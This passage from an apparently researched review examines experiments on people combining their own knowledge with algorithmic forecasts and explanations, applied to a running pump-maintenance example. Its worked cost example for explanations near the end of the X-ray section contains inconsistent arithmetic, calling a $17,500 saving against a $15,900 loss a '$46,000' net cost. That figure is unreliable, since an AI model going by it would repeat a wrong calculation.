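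In a third experiment, guidance steered people away from averaging and encouraged them to use only their private information when deciding how far to depart from the algorithm. Error fell by 34%, a larger drop than the earlier 25%, as expected from the table above. But the two figures come from separate experiments, so the nine-point difference is not a clean measure of what the guidance added.

The same guidance would work well for two of the three pumps, since it would let the technician adjust for the grit but not for the rough bearing. The wet pump is harder because bearing temperature is on the list, so a technician who follows the guidance literally might conclude that the model has already accounted for the cool bearing. But the technician knows why the bearing is cool, and that reason makes the reading misleading. The demand experiment had no equivalent case, because a high value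 of the private feature never changed what the public feature meant.

The formula also treats the two features as uncorrelated, which may not hold in plant data. Suppose that each extra unit of the public feature came with an average of 0.4 extra units of the private one. An algorithm trained only on the public feature would learn a coefficient of 1.6 + 0.75 × 0.4 = 1.9 instead of 1.6, so its forecasts would already include part of the private feature's effect. For a product 10 units above average on the public feature and 4 above on the private one, the algorithm would already add the right amount for both. A participant who added three more for the private feature would count it twice, despite having an accurate list of inputs. Motor current caused the same problem earlier, when it served as a proxy for grit.

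### Reminding people what the model lacks

A plant could also tell technicians what information the model lacks. Holstein, De-Arteaga and colleagues (2022) tested this approach with 664 people in the United States in *Toward Supporting Perceptual Complementarity in Human-AI Collaboration via Reflection on Unobservables*. "Unobservables" are facts that affect the outcome but are unavailable to the model. Earlier interviews had given the researchers reason to think that people need help with unobservables. Staff who screened calls to a child-abuse hotline were unsure what information their risk model received and wanted the software to make this clearer.

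Participants priced 24 houses in Ames, Iowa, with a model's estimate beside each one. They saw eight of the characteristics that best predicted price, such as the year of construction and the number of bathrooms, but the model lacked some of these. (In the pricing experiment by Guo, Wu and colleagues, also on Ames houses, the model had the extra facts instead.) For the first 12 houses, participants learned the true price after each guess. For the last 12 they got no feedback, and the most accurate tenth earned an extra $6, which doubled their pay.

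The task had three versions. One had no prompts about unobservables. Another made people aware of them during the 12 practice houses, and the third also reminded people, for each house, which characteristics the model lacked.

The house-by-house reminders led people to base their prices more often on a mixture of the model's estimate and their own judgment, but did not make them more accurate. In all three versions, people with the model's help were more accurate than the model alone, so they were using some of the extra information without being prompted.

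Among people with less experience browsing homes for sale, awareness training on its own made the prices less accurate. The reminders reduced this harm. Perhaps being told only that the model was missing something gave novices a reason to distrust every estimate, and the reminders helped by naming a missing characteristic they could check. A new technician might react the same way to a general warning that the model misses some conditions.

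These results look less encouraging than the 25% improvement in the demand experiment, but differences between the tasks could explain the gap. The house-pricing participants had to weigh eight characteristics instead of two, and they may have known that the model lacked a characteristic without knowing what it was worth in dollars. The shift towards a mixture may not be progress either, because someone who averages the model's price with a complete estimate of their own is still using naive advice weighting, even if the reminder prompted them to do it. Holstein and colleagues suggest further study of the type of missing information, the amount of material people must read and the feedback they receive.

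This is a reason to expect only a modest benefit from the pump display's question, "Is anything else about this machine unusual today?" The question may remind the technician of the sand in the strainer, but the technician still has to judge how the sand affects the risk.

### Child-welfare screeners and a faulty score

Those experiments used volunteers and tidy data. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studied people doing their real jobs, which was possible because of a software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. The county's child-welfare hotline introduced a risk tool in August 2016. For each call about possible abuse or neglect, the tool showed a score from 1 to 20, calculated from government records on the family. A worker then decided whether the county should investigate. The tool marked the highest-risk cases as mandatory investigations,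 and workers needed a supervisor's approval to close one.

The fault made database queries return zero for some of the tool's inputs, which were counts and yes-or-no facts that should have had other values. Most scores were still correct or very close, but some were wrong enough to move a case across the threshold for mandatory investigation. De-Arteaga and colleagues later recalculated the scores and compared what workers did when the displayed score was right and when it was wrong.

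Workers changed their decisions after the tool arrived, so they weren't ignoring it. But they were less likely to follow a recommendation when the score behind it was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval. The tool showed them only the score, so they did this without seeing a list of factors.

The hotline staff could check the score against their conversation with the caller, which the tool did not have, and against many of the same government records the tool used. A low score would have seemed odd to someone who had just read a long family history. The closest equivalent in the plant is the overhaul that the log records but the crew never did. A display that lists current input values would make that error easier to find than it was for the hotline staff, who had to infer input errors from the score.

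The study is limited as evidence about private information. Nobody assigned the wrong scores at random. Some mismatches arose because the facts of a case changed between the call and the recalculation, for instance when someone identified a different person as the perpetrator. And a worker who departed from a wrong score may have relied on the call alone, without suspecting the tool. That would still be useful for the family, but it would be weak evidence that people can recognise a faulty forecast.

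People may also catch errors more readily in one direction than the other. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research on judges in Maryland, who sometimes received sentencing recommendations with clerical errors. For violent offences, the judges tended to follow recommendations that were mistakenly lenient and discount those that were too harsh. A busy maintenance crew might similarly favour forecasts that save it work. If so, the technician would be quicker to question an unnecessary service than the 6% forecast that would leave a wet bearing running.

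### When the person and the model share the same evidence

Experts don't necessarily combine information better than volunteers do. Nikhil Agarwal, Alex Moehring, Pranav Rajpurkar and Tobias Salz studied radiologists who had help from an AI system. Their abstract, which Marginal Revolution's *Against human-AI collaboration* (2023) reprints, reports that the radiologists gave the AI's prediction too little weight compared with their own reading. They also failed to allow for the overlap between the two, which is to be expected when a person and a program look at the same scan.

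The second mistake is double counting, as in the case of the rough bearing. In *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) mathematically model a person who has private information, receives a recommendation and may combine the two badly. In their model, part of the effect of AI assistance comes from what the recommendation adds to what the person already knows. If it adds little, even a very accurate recommendation is of little use.

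Agarwal's team argued from the radiology results that, unless someone can correct these mistakes, it is best to give each case either to a radiologist or to the AI, and rarely to a radiologist with AI assistance. Agarwal and Moehring (2025) reached a similar view in later work on fact-checking. People responded too weakly when the AI was confident, more because they overrated their own information than because they doubted the AI. The best policy was to let the AI decide the cases where it was confident and give people the uncertain ones along with its prediction. Most of the benefit came from dividing the cases this way, and showing people the AI's prediction added a negligible amount.

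A plant that copied this policy would sort its pumps by the model's confidence, so a technician might never review the wet pump, which the model gives a 94% chance of surviving. Sorting by confidence works if the model's confidence is low in the cases where people have something to add. But the drip makes the pump look safer to the model, as does a stuck sensor that repeats a normal reading. A plant could still automate part of its work, but it should divide the pumps by how likely a technician is to see something the model can't, which is more likely for pumps that stand outdoors or share a water supply with a building site.

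The finding about overconfidence is harder to dismiss. Technicians who overrate their ability to diagnose faults by ear will find a reason to override the model on most pumps. Showing them the model's inputs may not prevent this, because almost any observation can seem different from the readings listed.

### Telling people where the model is weak

Instead of disclosing the model's inputs, a display could report how often the model is right about cases like this one. Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Beyond Predictions* with 272 people, who judged whether individuals in California earned more than $80,000 a year. Participants saw facts such as age, education and weekly working hours, and most also received a suggestion from a model that was 80% accurate.

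Behzad and colleagues trained a decision tree to predict which of the model's answers would be wrong. The tree sorted people into groups with similar characteristics. One group of participants saw the model's accuracy both overall and for similar individuals, for example 80% and 82.5%. Another group saw the model's own confidence in each suggestion. After ten practice cases, all participants judged 40 more and learned after each one whether they had been right.

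| What participants saw | Average share of correct answers |
|---|---|
| No suggestion from the model | 78.0% |
| Suggestion only | 79.0% |
| Suggestion and the model's overall accuracy | 79.6% |
| Suggestion and the model's confidence | 82.5% |
| Suggestion and the model's accuracy in similar cases | 81.5% |

Only the last two groups did significantly better than people who saw no suggestion. They were also the only groups to average more than 80%, the score anyone could have earned by accepting every suggestion. So information about the particular case helped, and a general accuracy figure did little. But the more elaborate report on the model's weaknesses was no better than a plain confidence score. Behzad and colleagues say the report calibrated people's trust slightly better, though the differences between the two groups were not statistically significant.

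The most important result for local conditions comes from the eight cases where the model was wrong. The researchers chose these cases so that the confidence and accuracy figures were suitably low in four of them and misleadingly high in the other four. When the figures were low, the odds of following the wrong answer were about 39% lower with the confidence score and 45% lower with the accuracy figure than among people who saw only the suggestion. When the figures were misleadingly high, the odds were about 2.8 times as high with the confidence score and 1.9 times as high with the accuracy figure as with the suggestion alone.

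The wet pump belongs with the second set. It has the same inputs as a dry pump with a healthy, cool bearing, so any software that groups pumps by their inputs will put the two together. If the model has been right about 95% of such pumps, the display will show 95%, and a technician who was wondering about the gutter may dismiss the concern. That figure is accurate for the other pumps but misleading for this one because, like the forecast, it is based on inputs that don't show the pump is wet.

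Participants in this study had no information that the researchers had deliberately withheld from the model, so the experiment can't show how someone would weigh a reassuring figure against a visible leak. The results do suggest that such a figure would be useful where the model's weakness appears in the recorded data. If the model often fails on pumps that have just restarted, and the records include the start time, the display can warn technicians about that. But once analysts have found such a pattern, they can often improve the model instead.

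### When is a second opinion certain to help?

A plant usually has a long record of its model's forecasts and the failures that followed. It rarely has one for its technicians' warnings, so it can't be sure how much to rely on them. In *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, Byun and Wilder (2026) analyse this kind of problem with the roles reversed. In their model, a person knows how good their own estimates are but is unsure how good an AI's are. They ask when the person can use the AI's estimate and be certain of doing better on average than without it.

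If the person knew exactly how the AI's estimates relate to the truth, any new information in them would help. Without that knowledge, the person needs a cautious rule:

new estimate = own estimate + b × (AI's estimate − the AI estimate that one would expect, given one's own)

The bracket contains only the surprise in the AI's estimate, and b is a small positive number. Byun and Wilder prove that such a rule reduces the average squared error if the AI's estimates rise with the truth by at least some known amount and the AI's errors don't tend to go in the same direction as the person's.

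The condition on errors matters because the person and the AI may tend to overestimate the same cases. If they do, an unexpectedly high estimate from the AI may be a sign that the person's estimate is also too high, in which case raising it would make it worse. If their errors tend to go in opposite directions, a high estimate from the AI is a better reason for the person to raise theirs.

Some overlap is tolerable, and Byun and Wilder give the exact limit:

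largest shared error < smallest link between the AI's estimates and the truth × share of the variation in the person's estimates that is noise

The shared error and the link are both covariances, which measure how much two quantities vary together. The less noise there is in the person's estimates, the smaller the shared error must be. If the link is at least 10, the shared error must be below 4 when noise makes up 40% of the variation in those estimates, and below 1 when noise makes up 10%.

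The algebra still holds if the two sources swap roles, so the plant can use it to ask when it is safe to adjust a model's forecast for a technician's warning. A visible leak meets the condition about errors fairly well, because the water causes the model's error on the wet pump, and the technician, who can see the water, doesn't share that error. A rough noise meets it less well, because a loose mounting bolt could raise the sensor reading and also make the pump sound damaged, so that both the model and the technician overestimate the risk.

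Byun and Wilder extend the result to yes-or-no decisions, where someone should act if the chance of success is above a certain threshold. Under their rule, the original decision changes only if the estimate still crosses that threshold under the most cautious assumptions. For the gritty pump, this would mean using the lowest plausible effect of grit. If the technician thinks that grit multiplies the odds of failure by between 1.5 and 3, the low end raises the 6% forecast to 8.7%, and the pump needs servicing. If the range starts at 1.2, the low end raises the forecast to only 7.1%, and the pump keeps running.

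This caution protects the plant from technicians whose warnings are nearly worthless, but it gives up some of the benefit from those whose best guesses are good. A technician whose best guess is that grit doubles the odds would put the risk at 11%, which is high enough to make servicing worthwhile even if the true multiplier might be as low as 1.2.

To see how often the favourable conditions occur, Byun and Wilder compared people's forecasts with those of GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini. On a benchmark with 7,383 human forecasts of real events, the correlation between the people's errors and the AI's was 0.96, and the cautious rule did not improve the forecasts. On forecasts of the results of 43 social science experiments, the correlation was 0.22 and the rule reduced squared error by about 3%. Telling the AI to reason as a contrarian lowered this second correlation to −0.34 and increased the reduction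 in error to about 6%. This was the only one of 12 combinations of prompt and task in which the correlation changed from positive to negative.

The high correlation isn't very surprising, since the language model learned from text that people wrote and answered the same questions as the forecasters. A maintenance model and a technician have less in common, because the model uses sensor readings while the technician can walk around the machine. Together they may therefore do better than the forecasters did with the language model, especially on leaks and temporary repairs, but plant managers can't assume this for observations that depend on the same vibration or heat the sensors measure.

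### From a demand forecast to a pump

Researchers call it complementarity when a person and a model together do better than either would alone. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) discusses two possible reasons for this, given by Hemmer and colleagues (2025). One side may have information the other lacks, or it may be better at using the information they share. The technician's advantage is mainly having information the model lacks, and the demand experiment isolates this kind of advantage well.

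People's tendency to move their estimates partway toward a forecast probably carries over to maintenance, because it doesn't depend on what is being forecast. Listing the model's inputs should help most when the list is short and the technician's private information is a separate quantity, like the water supply. It is less certain to help when the list has 95 variables, because a technician would have to search for anything related to water and might not recognise it by name.

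The experiment also made part of the job easier than it is in a plant. Participants received their private information as a number already labelled as relevant, whereas a technician has to notice a dripping gutter and decide whether it matters.

A better forecast improves a decision only when it moves the estimate across the 8% line for servicing a pump, so a 25% improvement in a forecast doesn't mean 25% better decisions. Suppose an input list reduces a technician's underestimate of risk from four percentage points to three. If a pump's true risk is 11.5%, the estimate rises from 7.5% to 8.5%, and the technician now services the pump. If the true risk is 20%, the estimate rises from 16% to 17%, and the technician services the pump either way. The list helps most with pumps near the line, and a plant with few such pumps would see little benefit even if every technician's estimates improved.

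The guidance from the third experiment, "change the forecast only for something the model doesn't receive", would suit the wet pump if it added "or for a reason to think that one of its readings is misleading". Technicians can follow the original guidance with only the list of the model's inputs. The addition also requires them to know whether the doubtful reading affected this forecast, which the factor display shows. None of these experiments tested the input list and the factor display together.

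## What happened when explanations were tested on maintenance and factory work?

Researchers have also tested explanations on tasks much closer to pump maintenance than demand forecasting or house pricing. Participants diagnosed hydraulic components, inspected circuit boards or responded to alerts from a factory press. The most important result for the wet pump is how often people reject a wrong recommendation, with and without an explanation, when they know something the model doesn't.

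There are many papers on explainable maintenance, but a paper can propose a display without measuring anyone's decisions. *Human-in-the-Loop XAI for Predictive Maintenance* (2025), a systematic review, covered 63 journal articles published between 2019 and early 2025 from manufacturing, energy and transport. It grouped their findings by theme, so it gives no average effect of explanations on decisions. It concluded that explanations must fit the workflow and the way maintenance staff think. That is sensible advice for designers, but only experiments can show whether following it improves decisions.

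### Twenty-four students and a hydraulic system

In *An Empirical Study on Automation Transparency*, Rajabiyazdi, Jamieson and Quispe G. (2021) asked 24 chemical engineering students at the University of Toronto to judge the condition of a valve, a pump and a cooler. Ten of the students had worked in the process industry. In each of 48 trials, a decision aid classified one component as normal, slightly faulty or failed, and the student then gave their own answer.

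The original model used 68 inputs, too many for anyone to check by hand, so the researchers cut them to five per component. They also set the inputs' weights themselves, using engineering rules and the original model's thresholds. To check the aid's answer, the students learned to read the five values from graphs, look up in a table how likely each condition was at each value, and average the results. For example, if the chances of failure for the five values are 80%, 70%, 60%, 50% and 40%, the average is 60%, so failure is the most likely condition.

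Each student worked through 12 trials with no explanation and 12 with each of three displays. One display was a chart of how much weight each input carried in the current decision, another gave if-then rules with the thresholds for the most heavily weighted inputs, and the third showed both.

The aid was wrong in eight of the 48 trials. In four of them it used an input that the imaginary company's guidelines did not allow, and in the other four it relied too much on a doubtful reading. Some readings were calculated from several sensors and could be noisy, so the guidelines gave them the least weight when they were within 0.5% of their thresholds.

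The results below compare each display with showing no explanation. An odds ratio of 1 means no difference, and a higher one means students did better with the display. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the display had no effect, and researchers usually want it below 0.05.

| Display | Odds ratio for judging the component correctly | Odds ratio for rejecting a wrong answer |
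|---|---|---|
| Input weights | 1.52 (p = 0.06) | 1.43 (p = 0.42) |
| Decision rules | 0.96 (p = 0.88) | 1.30 (p = 0.55) |
| Both | 1.23 (p = 0.33) | 1.43 (p = 0.42) |

None of the displays had a significant effect on either measure. Nor did they significantly change the students' trust, confidence, workload or speed.

### How much can eight wrong answers show?

Each student saw only two wrong answers with each display, so the whole group saw 48 per display. If the students had rejected 29 of the 48 without an explanation and 33 with the input weights, the odds ratio would be close to the published 1.43, but the difference would be just four decisions. An experiment would need about 500 wrong answers per display to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of this size, assuming the decisions were independent.

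The published estimate has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.6 to 3.4, so the input weights might have cut the odds of catching a mistake by 40% or more than tripled them. Rajabiyazdi and colleagues fairly conclude that explaining a decision aid does not necessarily improve performance, but it would be wrong to conclude that input weights don't help people catch mistakes.

The students could also do well without an explanation, because they had learned to work out the right answer and the readings and probabilities were on the screen in every trial. Seeing the weights let students spot a forbidden input directly, but they could still notice without them that the aid's answer differed from their own. A technician has no such method for calculating the true risk of a wet pump.

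Using a forbidden input also differs from missing a local condition. The aid broke a rule that the students knew, whereas the pump's model is working as its developers intended when it deducts four points for a cool bearing. Relying too much on a doubtful reading is more like missing a local condition. The student had a reason to distrust one reading, and the weights showed whether the aid had relied on it, much as the factor display shows the technician that bearing temperature lowered the risk. But the student could find that reason by comparing two numbers on the screen, while the technician has to look up at a gutter. The published results combine both kinds of mistake, so they don't show whether the weights helped more with the doubtful readings.

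### Explanations that compare

Other researchers at Toronto continued with hydraulic maintenance. According to the University of Toronto's *Human-AI Interaction* page, they did this work because there is no consensus on which explanations, if any, help the people who use them. Gentile, Donmez and Jamieson tested explanations based on comparison in two experiments, published in 2023 and 2025 and summarised by Gentile in *Publications*.

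A normative explanation generally compares a case with what is typical, as in "bearings on healthy pumps usually run at 50–60 °C". A contrastive explanation gives the reason for one answer over another, such as why the model diagnosed a worn bearing rather than a loose bolt. In the 2023 experiment, which had 24 participants, normative explanations sped up decisions and reduced reported workload. When the researchers added contrastive explanations, participants also became better at telling the model's correct estimates from its incorrect ones.

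This is more encouraging than the earlier result, because technicians have to tell good advice from bad. A plausible reason for the difference is that a comparison gives people something to check a reading against, while a weight shows only that the reading mattered, not whether it should have. But the two projects tested different explanations on small groups, so chance could also account for some of the gap.

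The 2025 experiment, also with 24 people, added counterfactuals to the other two kinds of explanation. They reduced false alarms and may have saved some time and effort, but Gentile calls the improvements minor and advises caution about the savings. For the pump, a counterfactual could show that the recommendation depends on bearing temperature, as the "forecast without it" column does in the redrawn display. However, Gentile's experiments measured how people relied on the model's estimates, not how they brought in facts the model lacked.

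Dutta, Josan and colleagues (2025) reported another diagnosis experiment in *Effects of Explanations and Accuracy on Human Performance and Trust*. They gave 30 people an AI assistant with high, medium or low accuracy, and each person diagnosed anomalies in one session with explanations and one without. With explanations, people performed better, as measured by correct diagnoses and speed, and reported more trust and confidence.

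People can perform better overall without catching more of the assistant's mistakes. Suppose an assistant diagnoses eight out of ten anomalies correctly. Without explanations, people accept six of its eight correct diagnoses and fix one of its two mistakes, for seven correct answers. With explanations, they accept all ten diagnoses, including both mistakes, and get eight correct.

In Dutta and colleagues' experiment, the assistant's accuracy had no significant effect on trust. The experiment split 30 people into three groups, so it could easily have missed a real difference. If the finding holds, explanations would be a risk for a plant because they would raise trust among people who don't adjust it to the quality of the advice.

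### Circuit boards at Siemens

The strongest result from a factory comes from a Siemens plant in Zug, Switzerland. In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration*, Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024) asked staff to inspect photographs of 200 circuit boards, 28 of which had defects such as missing or wrong components. The 48 people in the final sample had an average of 13.8 years' work experience and knew the products well.

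Every worker saw a quality score from 0 to 100 and a photograph of a faultless board for comparison. Workers read in the instructions that a score below 90 suggested a defect and that the model could make mistakes. A randomly chosen group also received a heatmap, which coloured the parts of the board that the model flagged as abnormal. Each worker had 35 minutes, or about ten seconds per board.

| | Score only | Score and heatmap | Model alone |
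|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | 95.6% |
| Defective boards found | 82.0% | 93.0% | 92.9% |
| Correct predictions followed | 93.5% | 98.6% | Not applicable |
| Wrong predictions overruled | 86.4% | 96.9% | Not applicable |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of good boards that someone approves and the share of defective boards that they reject. Workers who saw only the model's score did worse than the model did alone. Those who also saw the heatmap did slightly better than the model, and they took no longer per board than the workers who saw only the score.

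Only a few boards support the last row's apparently direct evidence that explanations help people catch a model's mistakes. The model's accuracy figures imply that it misjudged only five of the 200, passing two defective boards and rejecting three good ones. The published percentages are consistent with groups of 26 workers with the heatmap and 22 without. If those were the group sizes, the heatmap group accepted 4 of the 130 wrong predictions they saw, and the other group accepted 15 of 110. The groups clearly differed, but with only five misjudged boards, the difference could depend on the particular boards.

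Most of the improvement came from boards that the model had judged correctly. With the score alone, the average worker overruled about 13 of the model's 195 correct predictions, compared with about three with the heatmap. The heatmap also helped workers catch more of the model's mistakes, but only about 0.5 more per worker. It mainly reduced the tendency that Dawes and colleagues observed in experts to find too many exceptions to a good formula.

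Getting technicians to stop overruling good forecasts would also be useful to a plant, because it would reduce unnecessary services. But it wouldn't add new information to the decision.

### Looking where the model looked

The heatmap worked in a setting where people could check it immediately. It marked a spot on the board, and the worker could compare that spot in the photograph with the faultless example. Senoner and colleagues note that dust or a change in lighting can cause wrong predictions. A worker who sees dust under the coloured patch knows why the model flagged the board and can approve it.

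With both the water on the bearing and the dust, the model receives an accurate reading and treats it as a sign of the equipment's condition, while a person can see that it has another cause. The dust is visible in the photograph, but the pump's display doesn't show the gutter, so only someone beside the pump can see the drip.

The Siemens test therefore supports the claim that showing people what influenced a model can help them judge it, which is one step in the argument for factor displays. It gives much less support to the idea that explanations draw out knowledge only experienced workers have. When Senoner and colleagues repeated the task with people recruited online who had no experience with the boards, the heatmap raised balanced accuracy by 6.3 percentage points, compared with 7.7 for the factory staff. If the heatmap had worked mainly by drawing on years of experience, the factory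 staff should have gained far more.

The experiment also had no group that saw heatmaps in the wrong place, so its results don't separate the effect of the model's reasons from the effect of looking at the boards more carefully. This matters because highlighting random words helped people almost as much as LIME did in the fake-review experiment. In addition, 14% of the boards were defective, a higher rate than in ordinary work, although this applied equally to both groups.

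### The same method with X-rays

Senoner and colleagues ran a parallel experiment with 113 radiologists in the United States, who looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays. Heatmaps again improved balanced accuracy, from 79.1% to 83.8%. Radiologists with heatmaps followed 82.1% of the model's correct predictions, compared with 72.4% for those without, but they overruled fewer of its wrong ones, 50.8% compared with 57.7%.

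The heatmaps led radiologists to agree with the model more often, whether it was right or wrong. This may be because a highlighted shadow on an X-ray is harder to check than a missing component, since the radiologist has no picture of the same chest without a lesion. The accuracy figures again imply only five wrong predictions, so the drop is about a third of an image per radiologist and may be due to chance.

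The radiologists found 90.4% of the lesions with or without heatmaps, so the extra agreement did no visible harm to detection. Extra agreement could be more expensive in a pump room. Suppose an explanation had the same effect on technicians who review forecasts for 50 pumps, five of which are wrong. They would make about 4.4 fewer mistaken overrides, which would save the plant about $17,500 if each override would have led to an unnecessary $4,000 service. They would also accept about 0.35 more wrong forecasts, which would lose the plant about $15,900 if each hid a failure that a service would have prevented, at a net cost of $46,000. A clear improvement in accuracy would be worth only about $1,600. A plant that wants explanations to help with local conditions should therefore look separately at the cases where the model was wrong.

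### Explained alerts on a press line

*Effects of Artificial Intelligence Decision Support Systems on Operator Trust and Workload* (Apak, 2026) reports a study in which three experienced operators from a car-industry press line made maintenance decisions about four simulated problems with a large hydraulic press. They received alerts from a system trained on a month of data on 14 variables, including oil temperature, vibration and motor current.

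One interface showed the operators a warning and a standard error code. The other also showed the cause, an indication of the system's confidence and a recommended repair. Apak reports that operators worked harder to interpret the bare warnings and trusted them less consistently, so they sometimes followed an alert and sometimes hesitated. With the explained alerts, their trust was steadier and they understood the situation better.

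Apak measured response time, accuracy, workload and trust but describes the differences without giving figures, and presents the study as exploratory. Three operators each worked through four problems, giving only 12 decisions per interface. They faced the same problems with both interfaces, so they may have remembered some of them. The fuller alert also recommended a repair, so it could have helped simply by telling operators what to do.

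The operators in this small group were sceptical of alerts that didn't fit the normal running of the line, and even an alert that seemed correct could annoy them if it interrupted production. A factor display may have little effect on a technician who has already dismissed the alert because it came at a bad time.

Apak's study had the right people for a test of local knowledge, but its main weakness for that purpose is that they worked at a simulated control panel, with no local conditions to notice. Apak kept outside influences away from the workstation so that every operator worked under the same conditions. This makes the interfaces easier to compare, but it also meant that operators had no physical press in front of them. Apak describes operators on a traditional line as relying on sound and vibration, and the simulated panel gave them neither. They also couldn't notice an oil leak or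 a temporary repair.

### The experiment that is missing

None of these experiments tests whether showing technicians the factors behind a recommendation helps them account for a local condition when deciding. The demand-forecasting experiments gave people private information, but they tested a list of inputs and were not about machines.

A direct test could build on the example of the three pumps with the same 6% forecast. Technicians would inspect real or realistic pumps, some with water dripping on the bearing, some with grit in the strainer and some with a rough noise that the vibration sensor has already registered. They would have to notice these conditions without a written note. Some technicians would see only the recommendation, while others would also see the factor display.

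If the display works as intended, technicians who see it should service more of the wet pumps but no more of the rough-sounding ones. The gritty pumps would provide a check, since no row of the display relates to water quality. If the display increased servicing equally for all three kinds of pump, it would probably be making technicians more suspicious in general. Another group could see the input list, which should help more with the gritty pumps.

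Until someone runs such a test, the evidence from maintenance and inspection consists of these results:

| Study | People and task | Did they have information the model lacked? | Outcome with explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rajabiyazdi and colleagues | 24 engineering students judging hydraulic components | No, but they knew rules for judging the aid | No significant effect |
| Gentile, 2023 experiment | 24 people doing hydraulic maintenance tasks | None described | Faster decisions and less workload; better at telling right estimates from wrong ones when contrastive explanations were included |
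| Gentile, 2025 experiment | 24 people doing the same kind of task | None described | Fewer false alarms after adding counterfactuals |
| Dutta and colleagues | 30 people diagnosing anomalies | None described | Better performance and more trust |
| Senoner and colleagues, factory | 48 Siemens staff inspecting circuit boards | General expertise, but the evidence was in the image | Balanced accuracy of 96.3%, against 88.6% |
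| Senoner and colleagues, hospital images | 113 radiologists looking for lung lesions | General expertise, but the evidence was in the image | Balanced accuracy of 83.8%, against 79.1%, but fewer wrong predictions overruled |
| Apak | 3 press operators responding to simulated problems | General experience, but no access to the press | Steadier trust and less effort, with no figures |

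## When do explanations make decisions worse?

The radiologists who saw heatmaps overruled fewer of the model's wrong predictions than those who didn't, though chance could explain the difference. Other experiments provide stronger evidence that explanations can do harm. A technician who sees how the model arrived at 6% may invent a reason to correct it. Another may study the display so closely that they miss a strange reading, or follow the recommendation just because it came with an explanation.

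### Correcting a rule that looks easy to correct

DeStefano, Kellogg and colleagues (2022), in *Why Providing Humans with Interpretable Algorithms May, Counterintuitively, Lead to Lower Decision-making*, describe a field experiment at a fashion company whose staff decided how many of each product to send to each shop. Brown identifies the company as Tapestry, the owner of Coach and Kate Spade, in *Why employees are more likely to second-guess interpretable algorithms*, a summary from MIT's business school. For half of the decisions, staff received recommendations from a rule they could understand, a weighted average of the last three weeks' sales. For the other half, they received recommendations from a machine-learning model they could not understand, which used 16 weeks of sales, along with promotions and holidays.

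Staff accepted more of the opaque model's recommendations and did better with them. Brown reports that even where the two models performed about equally well, overruling the readable one led to more frequent stockouts, fewer sales and less revenue.

DeStefano and colleagues interviewed 14 employees, ten of whom made these decisions, to find out why. They call one cause "overconfident troubleshooting", which means rejecting a readable model's recommendation because you overestimate how well you understand a complex process. Staff made up stories about how the rule's inputs had led to its output, then overruled the rule because of those stories.

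Suppose a shop sold 10 handbags of one design three weeks ago, then 14, then 18. If the rule weights the latest week at 50%, the week before at 30% and the earliest week at 20%, it recommends sending about 15. Someone who can see this calculation may decide that a coach party inflated last week's sales, and send 11. An opaque model could also recommend 15, but the same person couldn't see how it reached that number.

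If the coach party was real, it is private information, and sending fewer handbags is sensible. But a manager sees the same override whether the story is true or invented. The technician at the wet pump has seen water on the bearing housing, but a colleague who has never been near that pump could read "low temperature, −4 points" and claim that those sensors always read low. One difference is that anyone can go to the pump and check for the water.

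An explanation can lead a technician to mistake bad luck for a model error. *The Effect of Interpretable Artificial Intelligence on Repeated Managerial Decision-Making under Uncertainty*, by Altintas, Seidmann and colleagues, points out that the best available choice can still seem wrong in hindsight, which may explain why people hesitate to use algorithms when outcomes are very uncertain. If the 6% forecast is accurate, about six in every hundred such pumps will fail after the model recommends waiting. After each failure, a technician who can see the model's factors can blame one of them, perhaps the deduction for low temperature, and then wrongly override it on the next pump, where the bearing is cool because it is healthy.

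The Tapestry experiment can't show that readability alone caused the extra overrides. The two models used different data and different methods, and staff have good reason to adjust a rule that ignores promotions when a sale is coming. Staff also knew that their colleagues had helped develop and test the opaque model. DeStefano and colleagues consider this a separate cause, which they call "social proofing", because people who are unsure tend to rely on the opinions of peers with the same experience.

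A plant could try this by asking respected technicians to test its model. But at Tapestry, peers were involved only when the model was opaque, so nobody knows how well this would work with a readable model. Involving peers could also make technicians more likely to accept wrong recommendations, which would be especially harmful in a case like the wet pump.

### The same advice with a different description

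An experiment can separate the effect of an explanation from the quality of the advice only if everyone receives the same advice. Haubitz, Lehmann and colleagues ran such experiments (*The Risk of Algorithm Transparency*, 2021) after developing a tool that helps an equipment manufacturer decide which spare parts to stock. The manufacturer had shown its planners how the tool worked because it expected that they would then follow the tool more closely.

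In the spare-parts experiment, 541 students chose which of 15 bicycle parts to take to a repair. Each repair needed exactly one part, and the selection could not exceed a weight limit. An algorithm scored each part by dividing its chance of being needed by its weight, then recommended the parts with the highest scores, up to the weight limit. For example, a 2 kg part with a 12% chance scores 6 and is chosen before a 4 kg part with a 20% chance, which scores 5. This shortcut doesn't always find the best selection, but it did in all 15 rounds of the experiment.

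Students who knew nothing about the method followed the recommendation completely about 77% of the time, compared with about 69% for those who read an explanation of it. Students who read the explanation also rated the algorithm as less competent and less reliable. Yet in a survey of 450 students in the same class, almost 95% had wanted to know how such an algorithm worked.

A forecasting experiment may explain what put them off. Haubitz and colleagues asked 509 people online to forecast demand for ten products from charts of the previous ten periods. Participants then saw an algorithm's forecasts and could revise their own. Some learned nothing about the algorithm, some read that it averaged the ten past values, and others read that it was a neural network and saw its calculations. Both methods gave the same forecasts.

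The researchers measured how much weight each person gave the advice, the w in the formula for naive advice weighting. Someone who starts at 900 units, sees a forecast of 1,000 and settles on 950 has given the advice a weight of 50%. The results below include the share of decisions that ignored the advice, which comes from *The risk of algorithm transparency* (Lehmann, Haubitz and colleagues, 2022), the journal version of the same work.

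| What people learned about the algorithm | Weight on advice | Decisions that ignored the advice | Average error (units) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 49.3% | 23% | 111 |
| It takes an average | 36.5% | 42% | 135 |
| It is a neural network | 55.6% | 20% | 107 |

The algorithm's error was 66 units, so all three groups would have done better by copying it. Demand fluctuated around a fixed level, and an average is the best forecast for such data. But people who learned that the algorithm used an average made errors 21% larger than people who knew nothing about it.

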